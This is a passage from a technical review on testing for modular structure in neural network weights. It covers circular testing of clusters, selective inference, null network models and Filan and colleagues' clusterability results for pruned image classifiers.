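| the same, with two output units | 23 | 1.04 → 1.1 | 0.95 → 1.0 |

The networks trained only to reach the target firing rate are the most useful comparison. Their recurrent weights also grew several-fold, but the ratios stayed close to 1. This is evidence against the idea that training in general, or sorting by activity in general, produces the pattern. The evidence is not quite conclusive, because these networks were not trained to distinguish the labels and their units may have differed less in their responses to the labels.

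The pattern did not depend on strong initial inhibition either. It was just as pronounced when inhibitory weights started only 1.5 times as strong as excitatory ones.

A network with a single output can solve the task by raising its overall activity for label 1 and lowering it for label 0, so the pattern might have been a by-product of that strategy. The design with two output units, one for each label, rules this out. In that design, overall firing was about the same for both labels, the two groups were nearly equal in size, and the inhibitory ratio rose to 3.1. The output error was 0.28, as in the main design.

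When units could have both positive and negative outgoing weights, the pattern did not appear and the networks performed worse. The pattern therefore depends on Dale's law as well as on the task. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the networks without this constraint relied on specific connections between individual units, which averages over groups cannot capture. If so, comparing within-group and between-group weights could miss the structure that matters most.

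Removing the connections among excitatory units, and preventing them from forming during training, eliminated the pattern and raised the output error from 0.28 to 0.33. With two outputs, the error rose from 0.28 to 0.37. The researchers take this as evidence that the pattern helps the networks succeed. But more than half of a network's recurrent connections run between excitatory units, so removing them removes much more than the pattern. A fairer test would be to remove the same number of connections at random and check whether the error rises less.

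The recurrent groups were also only part of how the network solved the task. During training, input channels that were more active for label 1 came to connect more strongly to excitatory units, and those more active for label 0 came to connect more strongly to inhibitory units. After training, inhibitory units received about half as much input weight from the label 1 channels as from the label 0 channels. These input weights alone would raise the network's activity for label 1 and lower it for label 0.

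Spike timing also affected performance. Shifting every spike at random by up to 5 milliseconds raised the average error from 0.28 to 0.4, although the weights and the number of spikes were unchanged, so neither the connections between the groups nor their firing rates can fully explain the performance.

The evidence from the rate-only and two-output networks therefore links the wiring to learning the task. The removal of excitatory connections provides weaker evidence that the wiring helps performance. None of the experiments shows what either group contributes.

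### What silencing the groups could add

To find that out, the researchers would have had to switch off one group in a trained network and measure the errors for each label separately. They did not do this, and the results would have been hard to interpret in the single-output networks. An output unit that receives no spikes gives 0 by default, so removing the 1 group would probably make the network fail on label 1 but not on label 0, whatever the group had been computing. Removing the 0 group would be more informative. If the network then gave 1 when it should give 0, that would suggest that the 0 group had been restraining the other group.

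The two-output networks would allow a better test, since each label needs its own active output. A double dissociation would show that each group matters more for a different label. Removing either group might instead reduce accuracy on both labels, because each output depends on the balance between the groups.

In *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026) silenced groups of units in networks with similar wiring. They trained 20 non-spiking networks, also with fixed excitatory and inhibitory units, to choose the most valuable of several offers. They then grouped units by activity and averaged the weights. Excitatory units favouring one choice drove inhibitory units favouring the same choice, and these inhibitory units mainly suppressed the excitatory units for the competing choice.

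Silencing the inhibitory units that favoured a choice reduced accuracy at least as much as silencing the excitatory units that favoured it. So did silencing the excitatory units that tracked the value of the chosen offer. Good decisions therefore required the opposing groups, but accuracy depended on a broad set of units, not on one self-contained group for each choice.

The same networks did contain functional modules of another kind. Battista and colleagues had trained each network on five tasks, and they also grouped units by how much their activity varied in each task. Silencing one cluster impaired a task in which the offers arrived one after another but left the other tasks largely intact. Silencing a second cluster selectively impaired a task with three options, and silencing a third, which was active in all five tasks, impaired all five.

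## A random weight matrix that passes the test

Zhu and colleagues grouped their units by firing. Researchers more often search the weights for groups, and a KS test on those same weights can then give a tiny p-value even when the weights are random numbers with no structure.

### Two groups in pure noise

Take 100 units and draw the weight between each pair from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each pair has one weight, the same in both directions, so there are 4,950 weights and no groups. To split the units in two anyway, a researcher can use the leading eigenvector of the matrix, as many clustering methods do. This is a list of numbers v<sub>1</sub> to v<sub>n</sub>, one for each of the n units, whose squares add up to 1 and which make the following sum as large as possible:

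$$\lambda=\sum_i\sum_j v_i v_j w_{ij}$$

The maximum, λ, is the leading eigenvalue. A positive weight raises the sum if its two units have numbers of the same sign, and a negative weight raises it if the signs differ. Putting the units with positive numbers in one group and the rest in the other therefore tends to leave positive weights within the groups and negative weights between them.

We can estimate the strength of this tendency from λ and the entries of its eigenvector. *Statistical test for detecting community structure in real-valued edge-weighted graphs* (Tokuda, 2016) uses the standard result that λ is close to 2√n for a large random matrix of this kind, which is 20 here. The matrix has no preferred direction, so the entries of the eigenvector behave like n draws from a normal distribution, rescaled so that their squares add up to 1. Their average absolute value is √(2/(πn)), or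 0.08.

The leading eigenvector contributes λv<sub>i</sub>v<sub>j</sub> to the weight between units i and j, and the rest of the matrix adds almost nothing systematic. Within a group, v<sub>i</sub>v<sub>j</sub> is positive, so the average weight is

$$2\sqrt{n}\times\frac{2}{\pi n}=\frac{4/\pi}{\sqrt{n}}\approx 0.13$$

The mean weight between the groups is about −0.13. The two lists of weights are then close to normal distributions with these means and a standard deviation of 1. Their cumulative curves are furthest apart at zero. About 45% of the within-group weights and 55% of the between-group weights are negative, so D is about 0.10. For an even split, with 2,450 within-group and 2,500 between-group weights, Smirnov's formula gives a p-value of about 4 × 10<sup>−11</sup>. Small corrections for the size of the matrix leave the estimate between 10<sup>−11</sup> and 10<sup>−10</sup>. Individual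 matrices vary more than that, but even a D of 0.08 would give a p-value of 3 × 10<sup>−7</sup>.

Weights within and between groups can also differ in absolute value if the units are clustered by absolute weight, as a researcher who cares about absolute weights would do. Taking absolute values without reclustering would hide the difference found above, because the two distributions are mirror images. But if we subtract the average absolute weight, 0.80, from every absolute weight and split the units by the leading eigenvector of the resulting matrix, the average absolute weight is about 0.87 within groups and 0.72 between groups, and D is again about 0.10.

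As the number of units n grows, D shrinks roughly as 1.02/√n, but the number of weights grows as n², so p is approximately 2e<sup>−0.26n</sup>. With 400 units, D is about 0.05 and p is below 10<sup>−43</sup>. With 1,000 units, D is about 0.03 and p is below 10<sup>−110</sup>. Looking at D instead of p helps in networks of this size, but in small networks noise alone can produce a fairly large D, about 0.2 with 25 units.

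The eigenvector gives a good split but not the best one, and a search that finds a better split makes a random matrix look even more modular. *When are networks truly modular?* (Reichardt and Bornholdt, 2006) used a constant, 1.5266, that physicists had calculated for the best division of a random graph into two halves. This constant replaces 4/π (about 1.27) in the formula above. For 100 units, the means then move out to about ±0.15, D rises to about 0.12 and p falls to around 10<sup>−15</sup>.

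### Too many ways to divide a network

There are about 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> ways to divide 100 units into two equal groups. Almost all of them show no difference between within-group and between-group weights, but there are so many that some show a large difference.

*Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* (Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, 2004) used this argument to explain why random graphs have high modularity. Its example is a graph of 200 points in which each pair has a 2% chance of a link, which gives each point about four links. If such a graph is divided at random into seven equal modules, each module contains about eight links. But the best division into seven typically has about 36 links in each module. That puts roughly 250 of the 400 links inside modules and gives a Q of about 0.49, well above the 0.3 that Newman took as a sign of a good division.

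How high Q can get by chance depends heavily on the number of links per point. Reichardt and Bornholdt predicted that the highest Q in a large, sparse random graph is about 0.97/√k, where k is the average number of links per point. This is 0.48 for four links, 0.24 for 16 and 0.10 for 100. By this formula, any random graph with fewer than about ten links per point would pass Newman's rule of thumb. This matters most for heavily pruned networks. In a fully connected network, noise cannot push Q so high. For the split of absolute weights above, Q is only about 0.04, even though the KS test gives a p-value near 10<sup>−11</sup>.

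McDiarmid and Skerman (2019), in *Modularity of Erdős-Rényi random graphs*, proved that the best Q falls in proportion to 1/√k, up to constant factors, when k is at least one and the graph is not almost complete. This confirmed Reichardt and Bornholdt's predicted rate and refuted the slightly faster decline of k<sup>−2/3</sup> proposed by Guimerà and colleagues. With one link per point or fewer, Q approaches its upper limit of 1 because the graph consists of many small pieces. As a minimum standard, McDiarmid and Skerman suggest that nobody should call a division significant unless its Q exceeds the typical best Q of a random graph with the same density of links.

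They also show that changing a few links barely changes the best Q but can completely change the best division. For example, two dense clusters joined by a single link may belong to the same group in every optimal division of a large graph, but removing that link puts them in different groups.

One safeguard is to multiply the p-value by the number of divisions that the search could have returned. There are 2<sup>99</sup>, or about 6 × 10<sup>29</sup>, ways to split 100 units into two groups of any size. After this correction, a p-value of 10<sup>−15</sup> is no evidence, and an even split would need a D above about 0.17 to be significant. The correction is crude, since many of the splits are nearly identical, and it still assumes that the weights are independent. But it takes one line of arithmetic, and a D that is still significant afterwards is much harder to attribute to the search.

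### Circular testing

Statisticians call this error, using the same data to choose the groups and to test whether they differ, double dipping or circular testing. It can occur without a neural network. Hivert, Agniel and colleagues (2022), in *Post-clustering difference testing*, drew 200 numbers from a single normal distribution, used a clustering algorithm to split them into two clusters, and compared the clusters with a t-test. Over 2,000 repetitions the p-values were far too small, because cutting a normal distribution at its centre produces halves whose averages differ by 1.6 standard deviations.

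The error can be very large. In simulations in *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (Chen and Gao, 2026), an ordinary test rejected a true null hypothesis in 85% to 100% of cases. *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026) reports that an ordinary 90% confidence interval for the difference between two clusters contained the true value in 37% of simulated data sets with no real groups, 86% with moderately distinct groups and 91% with very distinct ones. When the groups are obvious, almost any search finds the same ones, so circularity does little harm. It matters more when the groups are faint, which is when researchers are most likely to want a test.

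Finding clusters in one half of the data and testing them in the other can fail, as Gao, Bien and Witten (2022) show in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*. They generated 100 random points in a plane, clustered half of them, and assigned each remaining point to a cluster according to its three nearest neighbours in the first half. Then they compared the clusters using only the second half. The test still rejected the null hypothesis far too often, because it compared the positions of points that had been grouped by position.

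The test's validity therefore depends on how the second data set gets its labels. If someone could measure the same units' weights twice, with independent errors, they could label the units from the first measurement and run the test on the second. The test would be valid because the second measurement would not influence the labels.

Choosing the groups from something other than the weights, as Zhu and colleagues did, also avoids circularity. The input each unit receives is a cleaner basis for that choice than its firing. The permutation test described earlier suits groups chosen this way, but it fails when the groups come from searching the weights. In the noise matrix, splitting the units by eigenvector gives a difference in means about nine standard deviations above the average for random splits, so no practical number of random reassignments would produce one as large.

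### A p-value that conditions on the clustering

Sometimes the only data available for testing the clusters are the data that produced them. Selective inference then uses a selective p-value, which compares the observed difference only with chance differences from data sets in which the algorithm would have returned the same clusters, rather than with all the differences that chance could produce, as an ordinary p-value does.

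Gao and colleagues compute it for clusters of points by sliding two clusters along the line between their centres, leaving everything else in place. At each distance they determine whether the algorithm would still find the same two clusters. Let S be the set of distances at which it would, t the observed distance and T the distance that chance would produce between two fixed groups with the same true average. Then

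$$p=\frac{P(T\ge t \text{ and } T\in S)}{P(T\in S)}$$

In one of their examples, the observed distance is 4, and the algorithm would find the same clusters at any distance of 2.8 or more. Suppose, for illustration, that T exceeds 4 with probability 0.03 and exceeds 2.8 with probability 0.18. The ordinary p-value is 0.03, but the selective p-value is 0.03/0.18, or about 0.17. If the clusters would merge when moved slightly closer together, the selective p-value would be close to 1. A small selective p-value means that the clusters are much further apart than they had to be for the algorithm to find them.

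This method assumes normally distributed data and, in its original form, a known amount of noise. Chen and Gao's version doesn't require knowing the variances and correlations of the features, but it tests a stricter null hypothesis, that all the points in both clusters have the same true average. *Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces* (2026) extends the approach to clusters found in the features that a neural network has learned.

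*Exact Selective Inference for Spectral Clustering via Piecewise-Constant Graph Perturbation* (Nakamura, 2026) partly filled an obvious gap by covering spectral clustering, which uses eigenvectors, for graphs that link each data point to its near neighbours. As two clusters move closer together or further apart, such a graph changes only at a finite number of distances, where a link appears or disappears. The clustering cannot change between these distances, so checking one graph in each interval is enough. If link strengths vary continuously, the graph changes at every distance and the argument no longer works.

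That restriction would already rule out most weight graphs. A more basic problem is that these methods compute a graph from separate data points, each with its own measurements. In a neural network, the weights are already the graph, and each weight belongs to two units. A researcher could treat each unit's incoming weights as a data point, cluster the units and apply a selective test. But a small p-value would then show that the two groups have different average incoming weights, not that weights are stronger within groups than between them.

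### Splitting every weight

Ancell, Witten and Kessler (2025), in *Post-selection inference with a single realization of a network*, compare connections within and between estimated groups. They make two noisy copies of one network, find the groups in the first and test them in the second. Both copies contain the same units, so the group labels from the first copy apply directly to the second.

The method is easiest to follow when each weight w is an independent draw from a normal distribution with a known variance τ². For an equal split, draw a random number e with mean 0 and variance τ²/4, and set

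$$w_{\text{search}}=\frac{w}{2}+e,\qquad w_{\text{test}}=\frac{w}{2}-e$$

The two copies add up to the original weight. They are positively correlated because both contain half of w, and negatively correlated because e has opposite signs in them. These two effects cancel exactly, which makes the copies independent for normal distributions.

If this method were applied to the matrix of 100 units, the search copy would still show the spurious gap. In the test copy, D would usually be about 0.025 and would exceed 0.039 only about 5% of the time, which is the intended rate. Ancell and colleagues confirmed that their confidence intervals had the right coverage in 5,000 simulated networks of 200 points and in networks with no true groups, while intervals that ignored the search did not.

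The search is weaker because the first copy is noisier than the original. A network of 62 dolphins in New Zealand, linked if they regularly kept company, illustrates the trade-off. Because these links are only present or absent, the method is more complicated and the two copies are not independent, but the principle is the same. With a moderate amount of noise, the dolphins had more links within the two estimated groups than between them. With too much noise in the search copy, the groups became unreliable. With too little, not enough information was left for the test, so the interval widened to include zero.

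Trained weights violate both of the method's assumptions. They depend on one another, and nobody knows the variance τ² that they would have under a suitable null model. If the assumed variance is too small, the added noise does not fully cancel the correlation between the copies, and the test remains partly circular. The approach is still better than a plain KS test on the searched weights, but its guarantee does not hold for trained weights.

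### Re-running the search on null networks

A more flexible remedy is to repeat the entire analysis on networks without modules, called null networks. The researcher generates 999 of them, for example, runs the same clustering algorithm on each and calculates D for the groups it finds. The p-value is the share of all 1,000 networks, including the real one, whose D is at least as large as the real network's D. For the noise matrix, the null networks would also have D near 0.10, so that value would not be unusual.

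The search has to be rerun on each null network, because keeping the groups from the real network and shuffling only the weights would bring back the original error. As Reichardt and Bornholdt point out, the result also depends on the algorithm, since a poor one may miss a good division in the real network, in the null networks or in both.

The choice of null network matters at least as much. *Significance-based community detection in weighted networks* (Palowitch, Bhamidi and Nobel, 2016) proposed the continuous configuration model as a null, extending the idea behind Newman's Q. In this model, the chance that two units are connected is proportional to the product of their numbers of connections, and the expected weight is proportional to the product of their total strengths. The table compares this null with other choices.

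| null network | what it keeps | what it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| new random weights | overall mean and spread | shape of the distribution, differences between units, wiring |
| weights shuffled over all pairs | the exact set of weights | differences between layers and between units, wiring |
| weights shuffled within each layer | each layer's set of weights | differences between units in a layer, wiring |
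| links rewired at random, with each unit keeping its number of links | each unit's number of links | who connects to whom and, with weighted links, each unit's total strength |
| continuous configuration model | each unit's expected number of links and expected total strength | groups, signs, the exact set of weights |

An example shows why total strength matters. Suppose half the units are strong and half are weak. The weight is 9 between two strong units, 3 between a strong and a weak unit, and 1 between two weak units. If a clustering algorithm separates the strong units from the weak ones, the average weight is about 5 within groups and 3 between them, and D is about 0.5. Shuffled networks of any size would almost never have a D this high, so the groups would look highly significant.

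But the weak units are not a module, because each connects more strongly to every strong unit than to any other weak unit. The continuous configuration model predicts this whole pattern from the units' total strengths, and Q is essentially zero. Rejecting a shuffled null shows only that the weights are not arranged at random, which could be due to a few very active units. Filan and colleagues' shuffle within layers, whose results the next section describes, has the same limitation.

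The continuous configuration model does not allow negative weights, so it applies only to the absolute values of the weights. It also allows any two units to connect, but in a feedforward network only units in adjacent layers do, so the calculation would have to include only those pairs. Finally, the model takes each unit's total strength as given. If training has made one group of units strong as part of giving it a separate job, comparing the network with this model will discount some of the evidence that the group is a module.

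### Tests designed for weighted graphs

Tokuda avoids the search. The method first rescales the weights to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then divides them by √n. Without groups, the leading eigenvalue should then be close to 2, and random matrix theory describes how far above 2 it is likely to be. Tokuda tests the largest and smallest eigenvalues of both the original weights and an exponential transformation of them. The transformation helps to detect groups that differ in the spread of their weights. After correction for the four tests, the threshold for 100 units is about 2.09. This corresponds to a λ of 20.9 in the noise matrix, whose actual λ is lower, at about 20. Compared with the right distribution, the eigenvalue that led to a KS p-value near 10<sup>−11</sup> is therefore no evidence of groups.

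The test involves no clustering, so it cannot be circular, but it also does not identify any groups. It counts any difference between blocks of weights, in mean or in spread, as community structure. The strong and weak units above would count, and so would groups with stronger weights between them than within them. Identifying the kind of structure behind a positive result would therefore require a second step.

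The threshold of 2 also assumes that the weights are independent. Tokuda applied the test to correlations between the activity of 4,949 small regions of a human brain and obtained a leading eigenvalue of 31, which he takes as strong evidence of communities. But correlations between signals are not independent, because two regions that both closely follow a third must also resemble each other. This dependence could account for some of the excess over 2. Dependence among trained weights could likewise raise their leading eigenvalue.

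Palowitch and colleagues use their null model to search for groups. Starting from a candidate group, they add up each unit's weights to its members and calculate how likely such a large total would be under the continuous configuration model. Units with significant totals, after a correction for testing many units, form the next candidate group, and the process repeats until the group stops changing. Units that fit nowhere stay outside every group, which is useful for neural networks because most clustering algorithms force every unit into a group. But they calculate each p-value as if the candidate group had been fixed in advance, when the search actually found it in the same weights. To test the final groups, a researcher would still have to run the full search on networks drawn from the null model.

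### Repeating the training

Researchers can also train new networks from different random starting weights, which has no equivalent for dolphins or brains. A pattern that appears in every run is unlikely to be an accident of one set of weights.

Unit 17 in one network has no natural counterpart in a network from another run, because swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with all their connections, leaves the network's function unchanged. Groups found in the first network therefore don't show how to group units in the second. Matching units by their weights would repeat the mistake in Gao and colleagues' split data, since the second network's weights would determine the groups before the test compared them. Matching units by their responses to the same inputs is better, but responses depend on weights too.

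It is safer to run the search separately in each network, compare the network's D with the D values of null networks made from its own weights, and count each training run as one observation. If there were no modules and the null model were right, a network's D would exceed the median of its null networks about half the time. The chance that all ten of ten networks would do so is 1 in 1,024.

This approach avoids matching units but does not correct for an unsuitable null model. If training always produces a few very strong units, all ten networks will score higher than their shuffled versions, whether or not any of them contains a module.

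## Image classifiers clustered by their weights

Filan and colleagues clustered the weights of image classifiers, then shuffled the weights, clustered them again and compared the results. Many of the trained networks divided into groups better than their shuffled versions did, but usually only slightly. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), their first account of this work, covered small fully connected networks, in which every unit in one layer can connect to every unit in the next. The 2021 paper replaced it and added convolutional networks. Filan's doctoral dissertation, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (2024), restates the study.

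### From weights to groups

The weight graph described earlier has lines only between adjacent layers. It includes the input pixels and outputs for fully connected networks, but only the channels of the hidden convolutional layers for convolutional networks. Many convolutional networks use batch normalization, which rescales each channel between layers, and the researchers multiply this rescaling into the weights. They ignore any unit that pruning has left with no connections.

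They score a division into k groups by its n-cut:

$$\text{n-cut}=\sum_{g=1}^{k}\frac{W(g,\text{rest})}{\text{vol}(g)}$$

W(g, rest) is the total strength of the lines that leave group g, and vol(g) is the sum of the degrees of its units. In the six-unit example, the lines between the trios have a total strength of 0.4 and each trio has a volume of 5, so the n-cut is 0.4/5 + 0.4/5 = 0.16.

Dividing the n-cut by k gives the average share of a group's connection strength that leaves the group, with every group counted equally regardless of size. If connections were placed without regard to the groups, as in Newman's null model, a group with a tenth of the total degree would have nine tenths of its connection strength going to other groups. Because the groups' shares of the total degree add up to 1, the n-cut would then be k − 1 regardless of group sizes.

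Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, so the researchers use an approximate method called spectral clustering. It gives each unit a number, v<sub>i</sub>, in a way that makes this ratio small:

$$R=\frac{\sum_{i<j}w_{ij}(v_i-v_j)^2}{\sum_i d_i v_i^2}$$

A low R means that strongly connected units have similar numbers. Giving every unit the same number makes R zero but doesn't separate the units into groups. A more useful list is the one with the lowest R among lists whose average, weighted by each unit's degree, is zero. In the six-unit example, its values are roughly 1, 1 and 0.92 for units 1 to 3, and −1, −1 and −0.92 for units 4 to 6. Unit 3's number is slightly closer to zero because unit 3 has the strongest link to the other trio.

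These lists are the eigenvectors of a matrix called the normalized Laplacian, D<sup>−1</sup>(D − A), where A is the table of line strengths and D has the degrees on its diagonal. Each eigenvector's R is its eigenvalue. The full procedure has three steps:

1. Find the k eigenvectors with the lowest eigenvalues.
2. Treat the k numbers that they assign to each unit as the coordinates of a point.
3. Sort the points into k groups with the k-means algorithm, which places k centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats.

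The 2020 paper used four groups and the 2021 paper normally used twelve. To see whether a trained network divides unusually well, the researchers shuffle the weights within each layer, or the line strengths between channels for convolutional networks, and repeat the whole procedure. They made 320 shuffled copies of each network in the 2020 paper and usually 50 in the 2021 paper. A network that divides better than all 50 of its shuffled copies has a p-value of about 0.02, the lowest that 50 copies can give.

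### Small fully connected networks

Most of the experiments used networks with four hidden layers of 256 units. The researchers trained them on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, or Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. They trained each network for 20 passes through the data, then for 20 more while gradually pruning 90% of its weights. They also trained some networks with dropout, which switches off a random half of the units at each training step.

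Before training, the n-cut for twelve groups was between 10.2 and 10.4. Newman's null model gives 11 for a division chosen in advance, so the search had found a little structure in random weights. Training without pruning reduced the n-cut only slightly, to 10.02 on MNIST, compared with 10.17 for the shuffled copies. With pruning, it fell to 8.88, compared with 9.18 for the shuffled copies. All five networks in each condition had a lower n-cut than all their shuffled copies, and the same was true on Fashion-MNIST.

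The researchers repeated the test on pruned networks with other numbers of groups, using ten networks per condition and 320 shuffled copies of each. The results below are for ten groups, and the percentages are the n-cut divided by ten.

| data and training | trained networks | shuffled copies | networks that beat all 320 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7.14 (71%) | 7.40 (74%) | 10 of 10 |
| MNIST with dropout | 6.69 (67%) | 7.42 (74%) | 10 of 10 |
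| Fashion-MNIST | 6.98 (70%) | 7.26 (73%) | 9 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST with dropout | 6.46 (65%) | 7.34 (73%) | 10 of 10 |

In the first row, the trained networks are about seven standard deviations below the shuffled copies, so chance does not plausibly explain the difference. Yet an average group sends 71% of its connection strength to other groups. That figure would be about 90% if the division ignored the weights, and it falls to 74% with shuffled weights, so the arrangement of weights that training produced accounts for only the last three percentage points.

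Dropout more than doubles the gap, to about 24 standard deviations, but two thirds of the connection strength still crosses group boundaries. Studying one of these groups in isolation would therefore leave out most of its connections.

### Why two groups showed nothing

When divided into only two groups, none of the 40 pruned networks had a lower n-cut than all its shuffled copies. The average n-cut was between 0.31 and 0.33 for both the trained and the shuffled networks, far below the value of 1 expected under Newman's null model. Filan and colleagues concluded that their results probably hold as long as the number of groups is not too small.

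The layer sizes may offer a more specific explanation. Suppose the algorithm puts the pixels and the first hidden layer in one group and all the later layers in the other. Only the 65,536 possible connections between the first two hidden layers then link the groups, while the 200,704 possible connections between the pixels and the first hidden layer stay within the first group. If pruning removes the same share of weights from each layer and the remaining weights have the same average size in every layer, the n-cut of this division is about 0.34, close to what the researchers observed.

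Shuffling within a layer cannot change that figure, because it does not change the total weight between any two layers. If the algorithm did divide the networks this way, the comparison could not have found a difference. The low n-cut would also not have been evidence of modules in any useful sense, since the groups would just be early and late layers.

Grouping by layer may also lower the n-cut of deep networks when there are more groups. In a long chain of layers with equal total weight between neighbours, only a third of the strength of a group of three consecutive layers comes from connections to layers outside the group. This could be why an untrained VGG, a deep convolutional network, had an n-cut of about 8.5, compared with about 10.9 for an untrained three-layer convolutional network. Raw n-cuts are therefore a poor way to compare different architectures.

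### Convolutional networks and weight penalties

The results were much less consistent in convolutional networks. The researchers trained a small network with three layers of 64 channels on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They also trained a version of VGG on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They tried two common penalties on large weights. The L1 penalty adds up the absolute sizes of the weights and tends to push many of them to zero. The L2 penalty adds up their squares and mainly discourages very large weights. Each row of the table gives average n-cuts for five networks, each divided into twelve groups.

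| network | training | trained | shuffled | beat all 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fully connected, MNIST | L1, pruned | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| fully connected, MNIST | L2, pruned | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 |
| small convolutional, MNIST | no penalty | 10.69 | 10.67 | 0 of 5 |
| small convolutional, MNIST | dropout, pruned | 10.27 | 10.07 | 0 of 5 |
| small convolutional, MNIST | L2 | 8.05 | 10.25 | 5 of 5 |
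| small convolutional, MNIST | L2, pruned | 10.75 | 9.76 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | no penalty | 8.19 | 3.82 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | dropout | 8.84 | 8.28 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | dropout, pruned | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

The results don't support any general rule about trained networks. The small convolutional network trained with an L2 penalty had one of the largest gaps in the study, and pruning reversed it. Pruning and dropout together helped VGG but not the small network. In the 2020 paper, fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10 were also less clusterable than their shuffled copies.

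The L2 penalty caused another problem. Some fully connected networks had an n-cut close to zero because the algorithm had separated a few tiny, almost disconnected groups from everything else. Every group counts equally in the n-cut, so eleven tiny groups and one very large one can get a nearly perfect score. The researchers retrained these networks until the n-cut was well above zero. That was sensible for describing the bulk of the network, but it meant discarding networks because of their results, and the paper describes no matching rule for the shuffled copies.

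They also tested six networks that others had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, this time with 100 shuffled copies of each.

| network | trained | shuffled (mean ± standard deviation) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.800 | 8.213 ± 0.019 | 0.01 |
| VGG-19 | 7.330 | 7.655 ± 0.043 | 0.01 |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 ± 0.28 | 0.01 |
| ResNet-34 | 6.318 | 6.375 ± 0.001 | 0.01 |
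| ResNet-50 | 4.125 | 4.185 ± 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Inception-V3 | 2.906 | 2.938 ± 0.007 | 0.02 |

CHAI (2021), the Berkeley research centre that announced the paper, called ImageNet networks "significantly more clusterable" than random networks with the same weights. This is right in the statistical sense, as ResNet-50's n-cut is roughly 60 standard deviations below that of its shuffled copies. But the difference is small, and so is weak evidence of modules. An average group in ResNet-50 has 34.4% of its connection strength going outside the group, compared with 34.9% after shuffling. Inception-V3 has the lowest n-cut, but so do its shuffled copies, and the researchers attribute this to an architecture that is modular by design. They also tested only one trained network of each type, so the results do not show how much the gap would vary between training runs.

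### What the shuffle does to strong units

Shuffling a layer mixes the weights of strong and weak units, so all the units end up with similar total strengths. This can make a shuffled network far easier to divide than the trained one, as probably happened with the L1 penalty.

Suppose 225 weights account for nearly all the connection strength between two layers of 256 units each. In a trained network, these weights might join 15 units in one layer to 15 in the next, forming a dense block that is difficult to divide. If shuffling scattered the same weights at random, each unit would have fewer than one strong link on average, and the graph would split into many small pieces. The shuffled copies would then have a very low n-cut, even though the pieces would not be modules in any useful sense. A trained network can therefore have a higher n-cut than its shuffled copies and may still contain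 real groups.

Differences in unit strength do not necessarily cause the opposite error. In the earlier network of strong and weak units, separating the two kinds gave a large KS distance but an n-cut of 1, the value for two groups under Newman's null model. When the strength of each line depends only on the strengths of its two units, no division into k groups has an n-cut below k − 1.

Pruning complicates the comparison with shuffled networks because it may leave a weak unit with only one connection. The algorithm can then group that unit with the one it connects to, so that none of its weight crosses between groups. A trained network with many such units could have a lower n-cut than its shuffled copies without having larger modules.

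Filan and colleagues partly addressed this in an appendix by shuffling only the non-zero weights. This keeps the same connections between units, and so the same number per unit, but changes their strengths. The representative networks they plotted were still more clusterable than these shuffled copies, so clusterability depended on where the large and small weights were as well as on which units were connected. The copies were more clusterable than fully shuffled ones, especially for networks trained with dropout. Part of the original gap therefore came from which connections pruning had kept.

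The effect of weight placement was not always so clear. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* reports the results of this test for each network, and many of the pruned Fashion-MNIST networks trained without dropout did not beat all 320 of the stricter copies.

Neither shuffle preserves each unit's total strength, and neither shows whether pruning kept a pattern of groups or merely left some units with many more connections than others. Telling these explanations apart would require a null network that rewires the connections but keeps the number each unit has, which is one of the options compared in the previous section.

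### Does the task create the groups?

The researchers suspected that clusterability comes from parts of a network computing different things independently. To test this, they squeezed two MNIST images side by side into one picture. In the "halves-same" task, both images showed the same digit and the network had to name it. In the "halves-diff" task, the digits were random and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, such as 5 for a 7 and an 8. A network might sensibly process the two halves separately before combining the results. The researchers made equivalent tasks from Fashion-MNIST, using the numbers of the clothing categories in place of digits.

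| task, after pruning | trained | shuffled | beat all 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST halves-same | 8.92 | 9.04 | 3 of 5 |
| MNIST halves-diff | 8.46 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Fashion halves-same | 8.45 | 8.80 | 4 of 5 |
| Fashion halves-diff | 8.64 | 9.05 | 5 of 5 |

On MNIST, the gap between trained and shuffled networks was six times as large for addition as for matching halves, as the hypothesis predicts. On Fashion-MNIST, the gap was only slightly larger for addition, and the networks trained on addition had the higher n-cut. Addition was also harder, with 71–72% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST compared with 93–94% for matching halves. Any difference in clusterability might therefore reflect the task's difficulty rather than whether it had separate parts.

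A convolutional network scans the whole picture with the same filters, so the researchers put the two images in separate input channels instead. These "stack" tasks gave weaker results. Before pruning, four of the ten networks trained on the addition versions beat all their shuffled copies, and none of the ten trained on matching images did. After pruning, no network in either condition beat all its shuffled copies.

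The gap was clearer on a mathematical task. Each network received two numbers, x and y, and had to calculate 512 polynomials, each the sum of a different selection from nine terms such as x², xy and x²y². Since many outputs share the same terms, a network could calculate each term once and then combine them. After pruning, the n-cut was 8.01, compared with 9.30 for shuffled copies, and all five networks had a lower n-cut than every copy. This is consistent with the networks calculating terms separately, but the n-cut does not show whether any group of units calculated a particular term.

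Another experiment contradicted the related idea that different groups handle different types of input. The researchers mixed MNIST digits with images of vertical lines, which the network had to count. If each type of image had its own group, the mixture should have produced a lower n-cut than either type alone. Instead, the n-cut was 8.88 for digits, 7.36 for lines and 7.96 for the mixture. The mixture's n-cut was 8.26 when the two types also had separate sets of labels. Filan describes the results across data sets as ambiguous and "not predicted by any simple theory".

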